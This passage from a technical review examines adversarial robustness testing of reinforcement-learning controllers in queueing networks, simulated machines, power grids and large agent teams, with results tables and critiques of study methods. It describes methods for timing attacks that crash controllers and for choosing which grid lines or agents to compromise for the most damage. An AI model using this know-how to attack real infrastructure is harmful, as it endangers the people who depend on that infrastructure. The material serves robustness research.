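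The problem is harder if uncontrollable nodes react to queue lengths, because the operator's actions then change how those nodes behave. Liang and Modiano treat this as a Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities. Their algorithm, TUCRL, estimates these probabilities from experience and plans with the most favourable model consistent with the data, which makes it more likely to try actions it has little data on. To keep the number of states finite, it drops new packets once the total backlog reaches a threshold V. A higher V means fewer dropped packets but longer queues and slower learning.

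In a small test network, the uncontrollable nodes delivered one packet per slot only if the queue at node 2 was short and the queue at node 3 held more than ten packets. TUCRL learned to maintain these conditions and delivered packets at the full rate, while Backpressure and Tracking-MaxWeight delivered half. With the backlog limit V set to 5, the queue at node 3 could never become long enough, and TUCRL dropped about 60% of packets. *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) avoids a fixed backlog limit by switching to a stabilizing policy when queues become long, but the operator must already have such a policy.

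TUCRL could in principle learn to work around a node that attacks. McMahan and colleagues proved that at least one of the best attacks on a frozen policy is a fixed rule based on the state. A node that follows such a rule is an uncontrollable node with a fixed policy, which TUCRL's guarantee covers. But the operator's policy changes as it learns, and if the attacker adapts in response, the guarantee no longer applies. TUCRL also requires that the network can recover from every state, which rules out damage like the overflow in the load-balancing network.

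### When network events follow any sequence

In *Network Utility Maximization in Adversarial Environments*, Liang and Modiano (2017) had earlier studied a network in which arrivals and link capacities can change in every time slot. An adversary that knows the operator's policy may choose any sequence of arrivals and capacities. The operator sees the current slot's values before acting but doesn't know future ones.

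Such a network may have no long-run averages, so there may be no definite set of arrival rates that it can support. Liang and Modiano therefore compare the operator with an oracle that knows the whole sequence in advance and clears every queue by the end. Utility regret is the oracle's total utility minus the operator's, where utility might be the number of packets admitted. An operator could reduce regret by admitting every packet and letting the queues grow, so a good policy must keep both regret and queues small.

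No policy without foresight can guarantee this. The proof uses two links, and the operator can serve only one per slot. In each of the first 500 slots of a 1,000-slot run, two packets arrive for each link, and the link the operator serves can send two. By slot 500, each link has received 1,000 packets, but the operator has sent at most 1,000 in total, so at least one link has sent no more than 500. The adversary then shuts that link down permanently and sends no new traffic, while the other link keeps working.

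The oracle would have used the first 500 slots to empty the link that the adversary later shuts down, and the rest to empty the other. The operator has refused or can no longer send at least 500 packets for the link that was shut down. Serving the links equally doesn't help, because the adversary can shut down either one. The loss grows in proportion to the length of the run, so a longer run doesn't reduce it as a share of the traffic.

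A per-window limit restores the guarantee here too. Liang and Modiano require that, under the oracle's decisions, no queue receives more packets in any W slots than its link could serve in those slots. Regret and queue length can then both grow more slowly than the length of the run, but only if W does too. One method that achieves this computes, after every W slots, the actions it should have taken, and repeats them when the same events recur. Its regret and queue lengths are at most proportional to W. However, it needs a separate list of actions for each possible event, and the number of events can grow exponentially with the number of users.

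Unlike the jammer's window, this window W limits how far ahead the operator would have needed to look, rather than how long a link is out of service. The adversary may still shut a link down forever, as long as the oracle could have emptied it in time and no more packets need it.

### Learning when to block a controller

The adversary in that proof knows exactly when a link matters most. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find such moments. The attacker blocks commands sent to a machine, which keeps applying the last command it received. The simulated machines were a pendulum that must stay upright, a cart balancing a pole (CartPole) and a drone that moves in a vertical plane (Quadrotor2D). Each is a single controlled system, so the attacker has no choice of nodes and can learn only when to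 block commands.

For each machine, Haroon and colleagues kept four controllers fixed. One was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that sent a command every tick (0.04 or 0.05 seconds). The other three were trained by reinforcement learning to send commands less often. The attacker saw the machine's state and could block commands for up to eight ticks before choosing again. It was rewarded for pushing the machine away from balance and for crashing it, and penalized for blocking.

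They compared it with a periodic attacker, which blocked in bursts of four ticks regardless of the state, and a greedy attacker, which blocked for as long as it could whenever a one-tick prediction showed the machine moving away from balance. The table gives the average blocking time in seconds for episodes that ended in a crash. It also gives the success rate for attacks that did not always succeed.

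| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 1.40 (3%) | 1.08 (87%) | 1.14 |
| Pendulum, three trained controllers | 1.55–2.57 | 1.04–1.08 | 1.06–1.13 |
| CartPole, LQR | no crashes | 0.89 (95%) | 0.88 |
| CartPole, three trained controllers | 0.34–0.61 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.32–0.55 |
| Quadrotor2D, LQR | 1.99 | 2.07 (58%) | 0.76 |
| Quadrotor2D, three trained controllers | 0.60–0.92 | 1.56–1.85 | 0.65–1.24 |

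The learned attacker was the only one that crashed every controller in every episode, though one of the trained CartPole controllers failed in 31% of episodes even without an attack. The learned attacker's advantage was largest against the LQR drone controller, where it needed less than half as much blocking as either alternative. In one CartPole episode, it waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then blocked continuously until the crash.

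This attacker didn't always need the least blocking. On the pendulum it did no better than the greedy attacker, and against two of the trained drone controllers it needed 1.07 and 1.24 seconds, while the periodic attacker needed 0.60 and 0.64. Its figures are therefore only upper bounds on the blocking an attacker needs.

Haroon and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Let V measure how far the machine is from balance, starting at V₀ and reaching V_crit at the edge of the safe region. If one blocked tick can multiply V by at most G², the number of blocked ticks needed for a crash is at least

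ln(V_crit / V₀) / (2 ln G)

The bound is 9 ticks for the pendulum, 3 for CartPole and 5 for the drone, while the learned attacker averages about 23, 22 and 19 against LQR. The bound is calculated for a linear approximation of each machine, so it isn't strictly guaranteed to hold for the simulated machines.

For a fixed number of blocked ticks, the guaranteed limit on V is highest when all of them are consecutive, because every command that gets through lets the controller recover. Timing can therefore matter more here than for the wireless links, where lost transmissions add up. Against LQR on CartPole, the learned attacker used a single block of about 22 ticks, while the periodic attacker's four-tick bursts never caused a crash. Haroon and colleagues didn't test a random attacker. One that blocked half of all ticks at random would have about a one in four million chance of blocking any given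 run of 22, so it could appear harmless in a short test even if a well-timed attack crashes the same controller in under a second.

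## Line attacks on power grids run by reinforcement learning

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried shifts at once to other lines and may overload them, whereas a jammed radio link loses only its own packets. Much of the research on using reinforcement learning to manage line failures comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE began in 2019.

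### The task in Grid2Op

Competitors submit an agent that runs a simulated grid in Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the grid as a graph with substations as nodes and transmission lines as edges. Every five simulated minutes, the agent observes the grid's layout, the flow on each line, and how much power each site produces and consumes. It can then switch a line on or off, change the output of generators, or use batteries where the grid has them.

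The agent can also split a substation. Each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and consumers connect to. If the agent moves some of these connections to the second busbar, one node becomes two and the power takes different routes. This is much cheaper than paying generators to change their output.

The loading of a line, ρ, is its flow divided by the most it can carry without overheating. If ρ stays above 1 for too long, Grid2Op disconnects the line. Its flow shifts to other lines and may overload them too, causing a cascade of failures. The episode ends as soon as any generator or consumer is disconnected from the grid. *RL2Grid* (2025) lists other limits that Grid2Op copies from real grids, such as a waiting period before a disconnected line can return and a maximum rate at which generators can change their output.

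The opponent in Grid2Op disconnects lines, so the attack budget k counts lines here. The agent keeps control of the substations at both ends of a cut line, and the opponent can't make the line do anything worse than carry no power. It chooses only which lines to cut and when. In return, the damage travels faster than it does after a node capture in the models of the first section, where the harm reached a node's neighbours first and spread from there. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, use a standard linear approximation for the new flow on line ℓ after line e fails:

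new flow on ℓ = f_ℓ + L · f_e

where f_ℓ and f_e are the flows before the failure and L is the share of e's flow that moves to ℓ. Suppose that line e carries 80 megawatts and has a limit of 200, while line ℓ carries 70 and has a limit of 100. If half of e's flow moves to ℓ, then ℓ carries 70 + 40 = 110 and is overloaded. Line e was the dangerous one to lose, although its own loading was only 0.4.

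### The N-1 rule as a fixed-set test

Grid operators normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any one element, such as a line or a power plant. To test a policy against this rule for lines, a tester can take one line out for a whole episode, record the return, repeat this for every line and keep the lowest result:

F(1) = min over ℓ of E[G], with line ℓ out at every step

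Testing the policy against each single-line cut gives the fixed-set score with a budget of 1. This takes unusually little compute because a cut line has no actions, so the tester doesn't have to train an attack. A grid with 20 lines requires 20 runs of the frozen policy per scenario, and one with 186 lines requires 186. A budget of 2 would raise the count for the larger grid to 17,205.

The N-1 rule is stricter than this test in one respect, because it covers the loss of a line at any moment. An agent that starts the week without a line has time to rearrange the grid before demand peaks. A more demanding test would also vary when the line fails.

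Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, check the rule at every step instead. They simulate the loss of each attackable line in turn and score the line 1 if no overload follows and 0 otherwise. Earlier studies had either added up these scores or kept only the lowest at each step.

The average of the lowest scores at each step is the score against an adversary that can pick a new line at each step, which makes it a simple kind of state-dependent score. It can be lower than the score from a fixed-set test. Suppose that losing line A would cause an overload only during the day and losing line B only at night, with day and night equally long. The lowest score is then 0 at every step, even though the score for each line averages 1/2.

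Omnes and colleagues chose a measure between the sum and the minimum. They sort the lines from lowest score to highest and assign exponentially decreasing weights, so that the worst fifth has 95% of the total weight. If one line out of ten is dangerous to lose, the average is 0.9 and the minimum is 0, while their measure is about 22% of its maximum. This makes it easier to compare agents that all have some weakness, but the measure no longer gives the result for any particular adversary.

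### The opponent in the 2020 competition

Omnes and colleagues also designed the opponent for the robustness track of the 2020 L2RPN competition, which used a grid of 36 substations. The opponent could attack only the ten lines that sometimes closed for maintenance, which the agents had already had to cope without. It cut one line per day, at a random time, and the agent couldn't reconnect it for four hours.

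They wanted the attacks to do as much damage as possible but also to be spread fairly evenly over the ten lines, partly for realism and partly so that competitors couldn't predict them. They wrote this as an opponent that minimizes

E[G + μ · D]

where D is the difference between the number of attacks on the most attacked line and on the least attacked one, and μ sets how much evenness matters.

With μ = 0, this would be a worst-case adversary for the ten lines. A larger μ can make it give up its most damaging attack. Suppose that each cut of one critical line reduces the return by 10, each cut of any other line reduces it by 2, and the opponent attacks seven times in a week. Cutting the critical line every time reduces the return by 70, with D = 7. Cutting seven different lines, including the critical one, reduces it by only 22, but with D = 1. Once μ exceeds 8, the opponent does better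 by spreading its attacks. An agent that survives these attacks may still fail against an opponent that attacks the same line every day.

Omnes and colleagues used a random rule designed for both goals instead of computing the opponent that minimizes this expression. The chance of attacking a line is proportional to its current loading divided by its average loading, so unusually busy lines are more likely to be attacked. A line that usually runs at 0.3 and is now at 0.45 gets a weight of 1.5, while one that always runs at 0.8 gets a weight of 1. The rule doesn't calculate where a line's power would go after a cut, and the opponent never learns from the results of its attacks.

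In this report's terms, the attacker is a random adversary with a bias that depends on the state of the grid. If each line's chance of being attacked on any day averages one in ten, a given line escapes attack for a whole week about 48% of the time, so an agent that can't survive the loss of that line would still often finish the week.

Agents in the competition scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing nothing, 80 for completing a scenario and up to 100 for completing it at low cost. Omnes and colleagues ran several agents in this competition and in an earlier one without an opponent. The strongest agent from the 2020 robustness track scored 71 without the opponent and 61 with it, while one of the top agents from the earlier competition fell from 58 to 19. These results are consistent with a benefit from training against attacks, but Omnes and colleagues had only one strong agent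 from the earlier competition and didn't draw a firm conclusion.

The strongest agent was still clearly ahead on their N-1 measure, but two others, which had scored 52 and 45 in the competition with the opponent, did no better overall than a simple program that only reconnects lines and had scored 11. The measure checks for an overload before the agent can respond, so it measures how well the agent prepares for losing a line but not how well it responds afterwards. Omnes and colleagues think that those two agents relied mostly on responding after a line was lost. A fixed-set test would measure both abilities, because the line stays out while the agent works around it.

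### A learned adversary

Omnes and colleagues left training an opponent for later work. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues kept a competition agent fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary whose reward was the negative of the agent's. This state-dependent adversary chose which line to cut in each attack based on the current state of the grid. It could attack only once every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and its targets were also limited.

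They compared it with an opponent that picked lines uniformly at random and with the weighted-random rule of Omnes and colleagues. All three opponents attacked the same two agents, KAIST and PARL, which had won two of the 2020 competitions. Each opponent also had the same limit on attack frequency, so this is close to the fair comparison described in the first section. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days). The columns come from different grids.

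| Attack | KAIST agent, small grid | KAIST agent, large grid | PARL agent, large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Weighted random | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The learned attack was the most damaging in every column, but its advantage varied widely. On the large grid, random attacks reduced the KAIST agent's survival by 93%, compared with 95% for the learned attack. For the PARL agent, the learned attack brought the blackout forward from step 104 to step 7, 35 minutes into the episode. Testing with only random attacks would have made the PARL agent look more robust than the KAIST agent.

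The PARL agent had won the competition that used the weighted-random opponent, which favors busy lines. In this experiment, the agent survived longer against that opponent than against uniform random attacks, so favoring busy lines doesn't guarantee a more damaging attack. Attacks were also almost six times as frequent as in the competition, which explains part of the drop in survival.

The true worst case was worse than any of these figures. Pan and colleagues let the adversary attack only about a sixth of the lines and excluded those whose loss caused an immediate blackout. Cutting one of the excluded lines at the start would have given a fixed-set score of almost zero. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing agents, since no agent can prevent such a blackout by reacting afterwards. But a good score in this test doesn't mean that the grid satisfies the N-1 rule.

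Pan and colleagues also used adversaries trained on one agent to attack others. Without attacks, the KAIST agent survived 790 steps and the Nanyang agent, another competition entry, survived 451. Against the adversary trained on the KAIST agent, the KAIST agent survived 18 steps and the Nanyang agent 98. The adversary trained on the Nanyang agent itself took 186 steps to cause a blackout. Training against the intended victim had evidently not found its worst weakness, so the survival time measured this way is only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case survival time.

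To see how much of the loss they could recover, they gave the KAIST agent 100 further rounds of training while one of the three opponents attacked it. These results are from a separate set of runs on the large grid:

| Opponent in retraining | No attack | Random | Weighted random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Weighted random | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
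| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

After retraining against the learned adversary, the agent survived every attack-free scenario. Under attack, it lasted about five to ten times as long as before, but on average it still failed less than halfway through the three days. Retraining against random attacks helped much less, even against random attacks, and didn't help at all against the learned adversary.

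The figure of 333 needs some caution because the retrained agent was tested against the same adversary used to retrain it. A new adversary trained against this agent might have found other weaknesses. There is a hint of this in the table, where uniform random attacks now ended the episode slightly sooner than the learned attacks, although the learned attacks still led to a lower reward.

### Random opponents in current studies

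These experiments are at least five years old, and their agents are no longer the leading ones. Many recent studies still use an opponent that cuts lines at random, and trained opponents have not become the standard test. For example, *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tests agents on grids with 5 and 14 substations against an opponent that picks a line at random from a fixed list. Each cut line returns to service automatically, and a waiting period separates the attacks.

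In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) used random attacks to compare two ways of rewarding an agent. The single-objective agent earned reward only for keeping lines well below their limits. The multi-objective agents also lost reward for switching often and for moving the grid far from its normal layout. The test grid had five substations, and each episode lasted a week, or 2,016 steps. The table gives the average share of those steps that the agents survived.

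| Random line cuts | Multi-objective | Single-objective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.83% | 82.66% |
| At most two a day | 97.68% | 58.61% |
| At most four a day | 90.33% | 66.47% |

The multi-objective agents did better in every row, and their advantage was largest under attack. Lautenbacher and colleagues suggest that staying close to the normal layout makes a grid more robust, which is plausible because a fully connected grid has more alternative routes. But two results would not be expected if more attacks simply made the task harder. The multi-objective agents survived longer with moderate attacks than with none, and the single-objective agent did worse with moderate attacks than with frequent ones.

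The difference of 2.85 percentage points between no attacks and moderate attacks is most likely due to chance. The test used only two scenarios, each repeated with up to 20 random seeds. With 40 episodes in total, one blackout near the start of an episode would lower the average by up to 2.5 points.

Part of the single-objective agent's disadvantage may also come from how Lautenbacher and colleagues selected the agents. Each training run produced several multi-objective policies, and they kept the one that survived longest. They had no such choice of policies for the single-objective agent. If they chose the multi-objective policies on the same episodes that they report, lucky results would have raised those policies' averages.

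A random attack can also help the agent. Grid operators sometimes relieve an overload by opening a line, which reroutes the power, and the controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues does the same. A random opponent may make such a cut by chance, which a worst-case adversary would never do, so more frequent random attacks don't always do more harm.

The score of 97.68% is good evidence that the attacks were too mild, or the test too small, to distinguish moderate attack from none. We can infer little from it about the effect of losing the most important line. On a grid this small, Lautenbacher and colleagues could have removed each line in turn and reported the lowest score with almost no extra work.

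### Heavily loaded lines and several lines at once

Other opponents target the busiest lines. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peter and Korkali (2024) tested an agent on a grid of 14 substations and 20 lines, with demand raised by 25%. Each run began with k lines out of service, and they tried every possible set of k lines for k from 1 to 5. An opponent then attacked heavily loaded lines at every step. (As written, its rule cuts every line in the grid when none is heavily loaded. No agent could survive that, so the opponent in the experiment must have been milder.)

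Peter and Korkali (2025) repeated the test in *Quantum-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Security Assessment*, with a different agent and an opponent that had a limited number of attacks. Each run lasted at most 100 steps, or a little over eight hours.

Both studies try every set of lines, which is most of the work of a fixed-set test, but they report the average score instead of the minimum. An average can hide sets on which the agent fails. In the 2025 study, the agent survived 98.95 steps on average over all 190 pairs of lines. The average would also be 98.95 if the agent survived 100 steps on 188 pairs and failed at once on the other two, for a minimum of zero. Peter and Korkali do mention rare blackouts that depended on the initial conditions, and they note that this kind of screening can identify critical combinations of lines.

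In the 2024 study, the agent lasted an average of 95.10 steps across the 20 single-line outages. If the limit was also 100 steps, a single outage that caused a blackout after two steps would account for the whole shortfall. The agent would then fail the N-1 rule despite averaging more than 95% of the limit. The averages also rose slightly as more lines were out at the start, from 95.10 for one line to 99.05 for three, so they don't measure how dangerous larger attacks are.

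On larger grids, several lines can be out at once. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a grid of 118 substations divided into three areas. The opponent can cut up to three lines at a time, at most one per area. An adversary that could choose any three lines (k = 3) could cut all three in the same area, which might do more damage.

The 2026 L2RPN challenge, part of the European project AI4REALNET, has a similar opponent, whose rules Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe in detail. It can attack 22 lines in three regions, and each region has its own attack schedule, drawn at random before the episode. An attack lasts two hours on average, and attacks in the same region are nominally 32 hours apart. When an attack is due, the opponent ranks the region's lines by loading and is four times as likely to attack the most heavily loaded line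 as the least loaded one.

That bias is mild. In the region with ten attackable lines, the busiest has about an 18% chance of being the target, compared with 10% under a uniform draw. Attacks on three lines at once, the opponent's maximum, are very rare. At the nominal rates, each region is under attack about a sixteenth of the time, so if the schedules are independent, all three are under attack in about one step in 4,096, or one step every two weeks.

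### A controller that avoids attack

Another, more important rule in the 2026 challenge is that the opponent cancels its attack in a region if any attackable line there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed this and made their controller disconnect one carefully chosen line in each region whenever the grid was calm enough.

Across 764 test scenarios, the controller faced 62 attacks with these deliberate disconnections and 2,378 without them. The disconnections also raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706. This controller has no learned decision rule and chooses its actions by simulating them ten minutes ahead, but a policy trained against this opponent could learn the same tactic by trial and error without its designers noticing.

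An agent's own actions can strongly affect the number of attacks it faces. In the same test, a simple program that did nothing faced 1,226 attacks, while another that only reconnected lines faced 3,513, because reconnecting lines made its regions attackable again. The second program also completed fewer scenarios, 92 compared with 152. According to van der Sar and colleagues, most entries since 2020 have included a rule that reconnects lines.

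In such a test, the same opponent doesn't attack every agent in the same way. A high score may come from coping well with outages or from preventing them because the opponent follows a rule that no real attacker would. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. An attacker who could choose another line would benefit from the deliberate disconnections, because they leave the grid with fewer spare routes. For future tests, they propose adversaries that adapt their timing and targets to do the most damage. Even without such adversaries, reporting how many attacks took place alongside each score would make the results easier to interpret.

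### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored the same agent against both random and optimized line attacks. The experiment by Pan and colleagues is still the closest example.

The closest recent work studies attacks on the agent's measurements instead of on power lines. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tested one trained agent on a 14-substation grid against three kinds of false data. The random attack occasionally set a reading to zero or added noise to it, and each error lasted half an hour on average. The gradient attack changed the readings at every step, by up to 10%, to make the agent's preferred action look less attractive. The learned attack used reinforcement learning to choose when and how to interfere.

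Under the random and gradient attacks, the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time, except when the random attack ran at its highest rate and introduced a new error at every step. Under the learned attack, both measures fell below 30%. The gradient attack was also optimized, but only to change the agent's next action, and it changed fewer than two actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 53 for the learned attack. An attack optimized for only the next step can be weaker than a random one, a problem that also affected the attack tables in the load-balancing network.

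The three attacks didn't have the same capabilities. The learned attack could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, which the gradient attack couldn't do, so its lead doesn't come only from better choices. The results also can't be carried over to line attacks, because false data misleads the agent about an intact grid, while a line cut removes routes for the power but leaves the agent well informed.

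A proper comparison of line attacks would be fairly easy to run. Using the ten attackable lines of the 2020 competition, a tester could draw one schedule of four-hour outages and use it to test the same frozen agent against three kinds of attack. In the first, the same line would fail every time, and the tester would repeat the run for each of the ten lines and keep the lowest score. In the second, the line would be chosen at random for each outage. In the third, a trained adversary would choose it after observing the grid. Every run would have the same number of outages of the same length, provided the agent couldn't cancel any.

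## Finding the most damaging agents in teams of up to 400

A tester with a small power grid can try cutting every line, or even every pair of lines. But a team of 64 agents has about 4.4 billion possible sets of eight, and each set needs its own trained attack. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification*, the 2026 paper behind the first section's definition of a fixed-set attack, Li and colleagues search for a damaging set without testing them all. Their adversary trains a harmful policy for k agents, which it picks at the start of an episode and keeps until the end.

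All the agents in a team share one reward. Each acts on its own state and on a summary of the whole team, called the mean field, which gives the fraction of agents in each state. The mean field makes large teams manageable because no agent has to track hundreds of others individually. But it includes the captured agents, so they can mislead the healthy ones just by moving to unexpected states.

To choose its targets, the adversary needs recordings of normal episodes, the starting state of every agent and the total reward. It doesn't need the victim policy. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the method more useful to defenders than to attackers, since an operator can easily record its own system.

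Li and colleagues argue that agents in practice start in different places and meet different neighbours, even when they all run the same policy, so some sets of k agents can do more damage than others. Mean-field theory often treats agents as interchangeable, which would make every set of k agents equally damaging.

### Why the choice is hard

If a team's reward is the number of tasks still running, and capturing an agent stops a known list of tasks, then finding the k most damaging agents means finding the k lists that together cover the most tasks. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Any general method for finding the most damaging agents would also solve maximum coverage, so Li and colleagues conclude that their problem is NP-hard too.

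The most damaging agents are hard to find because the worst pair may not include the worst single agent. In an invented example with six tasks, agent A can stop tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4, agent B can stop 1, 2 and 5, and agent C can stop 3, 4 and 6. A does the most harm alone, but B and C together stop all six tasks, while any pair that includes A leaves one running. A tester who starts with A and then adds the most damaging partner therefore misses the worst pair.

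The proof concerns the hardest possible teams. If the damage from each agent adds up, a tester can measure the agents one at a time and pick the k most damaging. The problem becomes hard when agents' effects overlap, or when some agents do harm only in combination.

### Predicting damage without training each attack

In these experiments, training an attack on one set of agents took between half an hour and about four hours, so looping over every possible set, as RoM-Q does, would take too long. Li and colleagues instead train a predictor of how badly each agent will do under attack. Training it takes about an hour, and the same predictor then works for every set and every k.

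The predictor learns from 100 recorded episodes of normal operation. Li and colleagues first use these to learn an ordinary Q-function, and then learn a value function V whose target includes a penalty:

target = r + γV(s′) − (ε + ξ + εξ) · ‖Q‖

Here ε is 1 if the agent is captured and 0 if it is healthy. Values in between stand for partial control, as in the mixture of Tessler and colleagues. ξ is the share of the team that the adversary has captured, and ‖Q‖ is the overall size of the agent's Q-values, measured in the main experiments as the sum of their absolute values.

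If the adversary controls 16 of 100 agents, ξ is 0.16. A healthy agent's penalty at each step is then 0.16 · ‖Q‖, because some of its teammates work against it. A captured agent's penalty is (1 + 0.16 + 0.16) · ‖Q‖, or 1.32 · ‖Q‖.

The penalty replaces a search for the most harmful policy. An agent's expected return is the average of its Q-values weighted by its action probabilities, and an adversary lowers it by shifting probability towards bad actions. If the size of that shift is limited, the Fenchel–Rockafellar transform, a standard result in convex analysis, gives a formula for the largest possible fall.

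This step, which Li and colleagues describe as exact, is exact only under two simplifications. It holds the Q-function fixed, although an attack also changes which states the team reaches and how the other agents behave there. It also ignores the constraint that probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose one agent has two actions worth 100 each and another has actions worth 60 and 0. Capturing the first agent does no immediate harm because its actions are equally good, while capturing the second can lower the return by 60. Yet ‖Q‖ is 200 for the first and 60 for the second, so the formula wrongly ranks the first as more damaging to capture. The published algorithm also searches for altered actions with low Q-values, which may make the trained predictor better than the formula.

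Another limit is that the recordings contain only normal operation, so the predictor has no data on states the team reaches only under attack. It could miss an agent whose capture leads to an unfamiliar kind of collapse.

### From predictions to a set

Li and colleagues build the set one agent at a time. They score each addition by the fall in predicted value, averaged over the whole team. These scores add up to the total predicted damage of the finished set, so a method that maximizes their sum finds the set predicted to do the most damage.

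One method is greedy. It adds whichever agent causes the largest immediate fall in the team's performance, and takes less than a second in a team of 144. The other treats the selection as a decision process with k steps and solves it by reinforcement learning, so early choices can take later ones into account.

As written, the formula makes this search easier than the original problem because it leaves out the overlap between particular agents that made that problem NP-hard. The predictor's only inputs are an agent's own status and the share of the team that is captured, which is the same for every set of k agents. The predicted damage of a set is a constant plus one score for each captured agent, so the predicted worst set is always the k agents with the highest scores.

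For example, suppose agents A and B guard one gate, C and D guard another, and any captured guard can let intruders in. The worst pair to capture is one guard from each gate. All four agents have the same individual score, so a ranking could instead select A and B, which opens only one gate. Li and colleagues state that their method of splitting the problem preserves the worst set, but it can't do so for a team like this one.

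Another weakness of the greedy method is that it picks its first agent as if no others were captured, though that agent may matter less once half the team has failed. The reinforcement learning method can correct for this. A simpler fix would be to score every agent with ξ set to its final value and take the top k, but Li and colleagues don't report trying it.

Li and colleagues always train and run a real attack on the final set, so the measured return is an upper bound on the fixed-set score F(k) even if the prediction is bad. The bound may be loose.

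### Battle, Taxi and Vicsek

Tests of the method used three simulated systems. In Battle, a team of 64 or 144 agents fights another team. In Taxi, 50 or 100 taxis try to match supply to demand across a map of 10 × 10 zones. Vicsek is a model of flocking in which 100 or 400 agents steer to match their neighbours' direction. Its agents follow a fixed rule, so only the Battle and Taxi tests involve trained policies.

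The comparison includes random selection and four older methods. Degree centrality selects the agents that can observe the most others. PIANO, from research on influence in social networks, learns to pick nodes from a graph. RTCA improves a population of candidate sets by repeated mutation and selection. Bi-level reinforcement learning gets feedback only after it has chosen all k agents and the attack on them has finished training.

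The "random" baseline selects a fixed set of agents at random and gives them a trained harmful policy, as is done for the chosen set. The gap between the two sets therefore measures the value of choosing agents well, not the effect of a random adversary, whose targets change at every step.

The table gives averages over five random seeds, with their spread. Lower scores mean more damage in Battle and Taxi, and higher scores mean more damage in Vicsek. The "best older" column gives the score of whichever of the four older methods did the most damage in that row.

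| System | Agents | k | Random set | Best older | Greedy | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 64 | 8 | 298 ± 77 | 295 ± 13 | 288 ± 9 | 282 ± 17 |
| Battle | 64 | 32 | −153 ± 27 | −198 ± 56 | −214 ± 43 | −930 ± 63 |
| Battle | 144 | 18 | 731 ± 117 | 650 ± 50 | 611 ± 31 | 505 ± 31 |
| Battle | 144 | 72 | −1,809 ± 131 | −2,354 ± 871 | −2,580 ± 256 | −2,838 ± 483 |
| Taxi | 50 | 16 | 110 ± 7 | 79 ± 11 | 55 ± 9 | 65 ± 4 |
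| Taxi | 100 | 16 | 172 ± 75 | 141 ± 32 | 154 ± 9 | 187 ± 41 |
| Taxi | 100 | 36 | 884 ± 69 | 794 ± 13 | 770 ± 30 | 652 ± 23 |
| Vicsek | 100 | 20 | −227 ± 12 | −221 ± 14 | −168 ± 4 | −184 ± 20 |
| Vicsek | 400 | 80 | −884 ± 54 | −780 ± 90 | −711 ± 56 | −660 ± 87 |
| Vicsek | 400 | 200 | −295 ± 37 | −288 ± 47 | −256 ± 21 | −276 ± 38 |

One of the two new methods did the most damage in 17 of the 18 settings that Li and colleagues tested. The greedy method beat random selection in all 18 and the reinforcement learning method in 17. This consistency is better evidence than most of the individual results. For instance, with eight of 64 agents captured in Battle, the difference between 298 and 282 is far smaller than the spread of the random sets.

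The exception was Taxi with 100 agents and 16 attackers, where the older RTCA did the most damage. The reinforcement learning method did less damage than random selection there, though the difference was within the spread of results. Some older methods fell further short of random selection in Taxi with 50 agents and 16 attackers, where PIANO, RTCA and bi-level reinforcement learning scored between 139 and 162, compared with 110 for randomly drawn sets (lower scores mean more damage).

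In Battle, when the adversary held half of a 64-agent team, reinforcement learning scored −930, while every other method scored between −153 and −214. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does better with many attackers because it accounts for how they affect one another. The results at the largest k fit this explanation in Battle and Taxi, where reinforcement learning beat the greedy method for both team sizes, but not in Vicsek, where the greedy method won for both.

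The two methods were also much closer when the adversary had only partial control. With ε = 0.7 and the same 32 attackers, the scores were 167 for random sets, 74 for the greedy method and 55 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage over the greedy method grows from 19 points to 716 when control becomes complete. This increase may be real, since the captured agents might then be able to break the team's formation. But it occurs in only one setting, and its size is too uncertain to rely on until someone repeats the experiment.

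Scores in Taxi are hard to compare between rows. The worst-case return can't rise with k, as the first section explained, yet random sets scored 34 with four attackers out of 100 and 884 with 36. Li and colleagues don't explain the increase, and the scores may not be on the same scale.

A similar pattern appears as the adversary gains control. With 50 of 100 taxis drawn at random, the score rose from 793 at ε = 0.5 to 939 at ε = 1. Captured taxis under full control (ε = 1) could imitate any partial attack, so training must have missed a better attack. For the sets the reinforcement learning method chose, the score fell from 722 to 572, as it should. Part of the gap between random and chosen sets in Taxi may therefore reflect differences in how well the attack trained on each.

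### Which agents were critical

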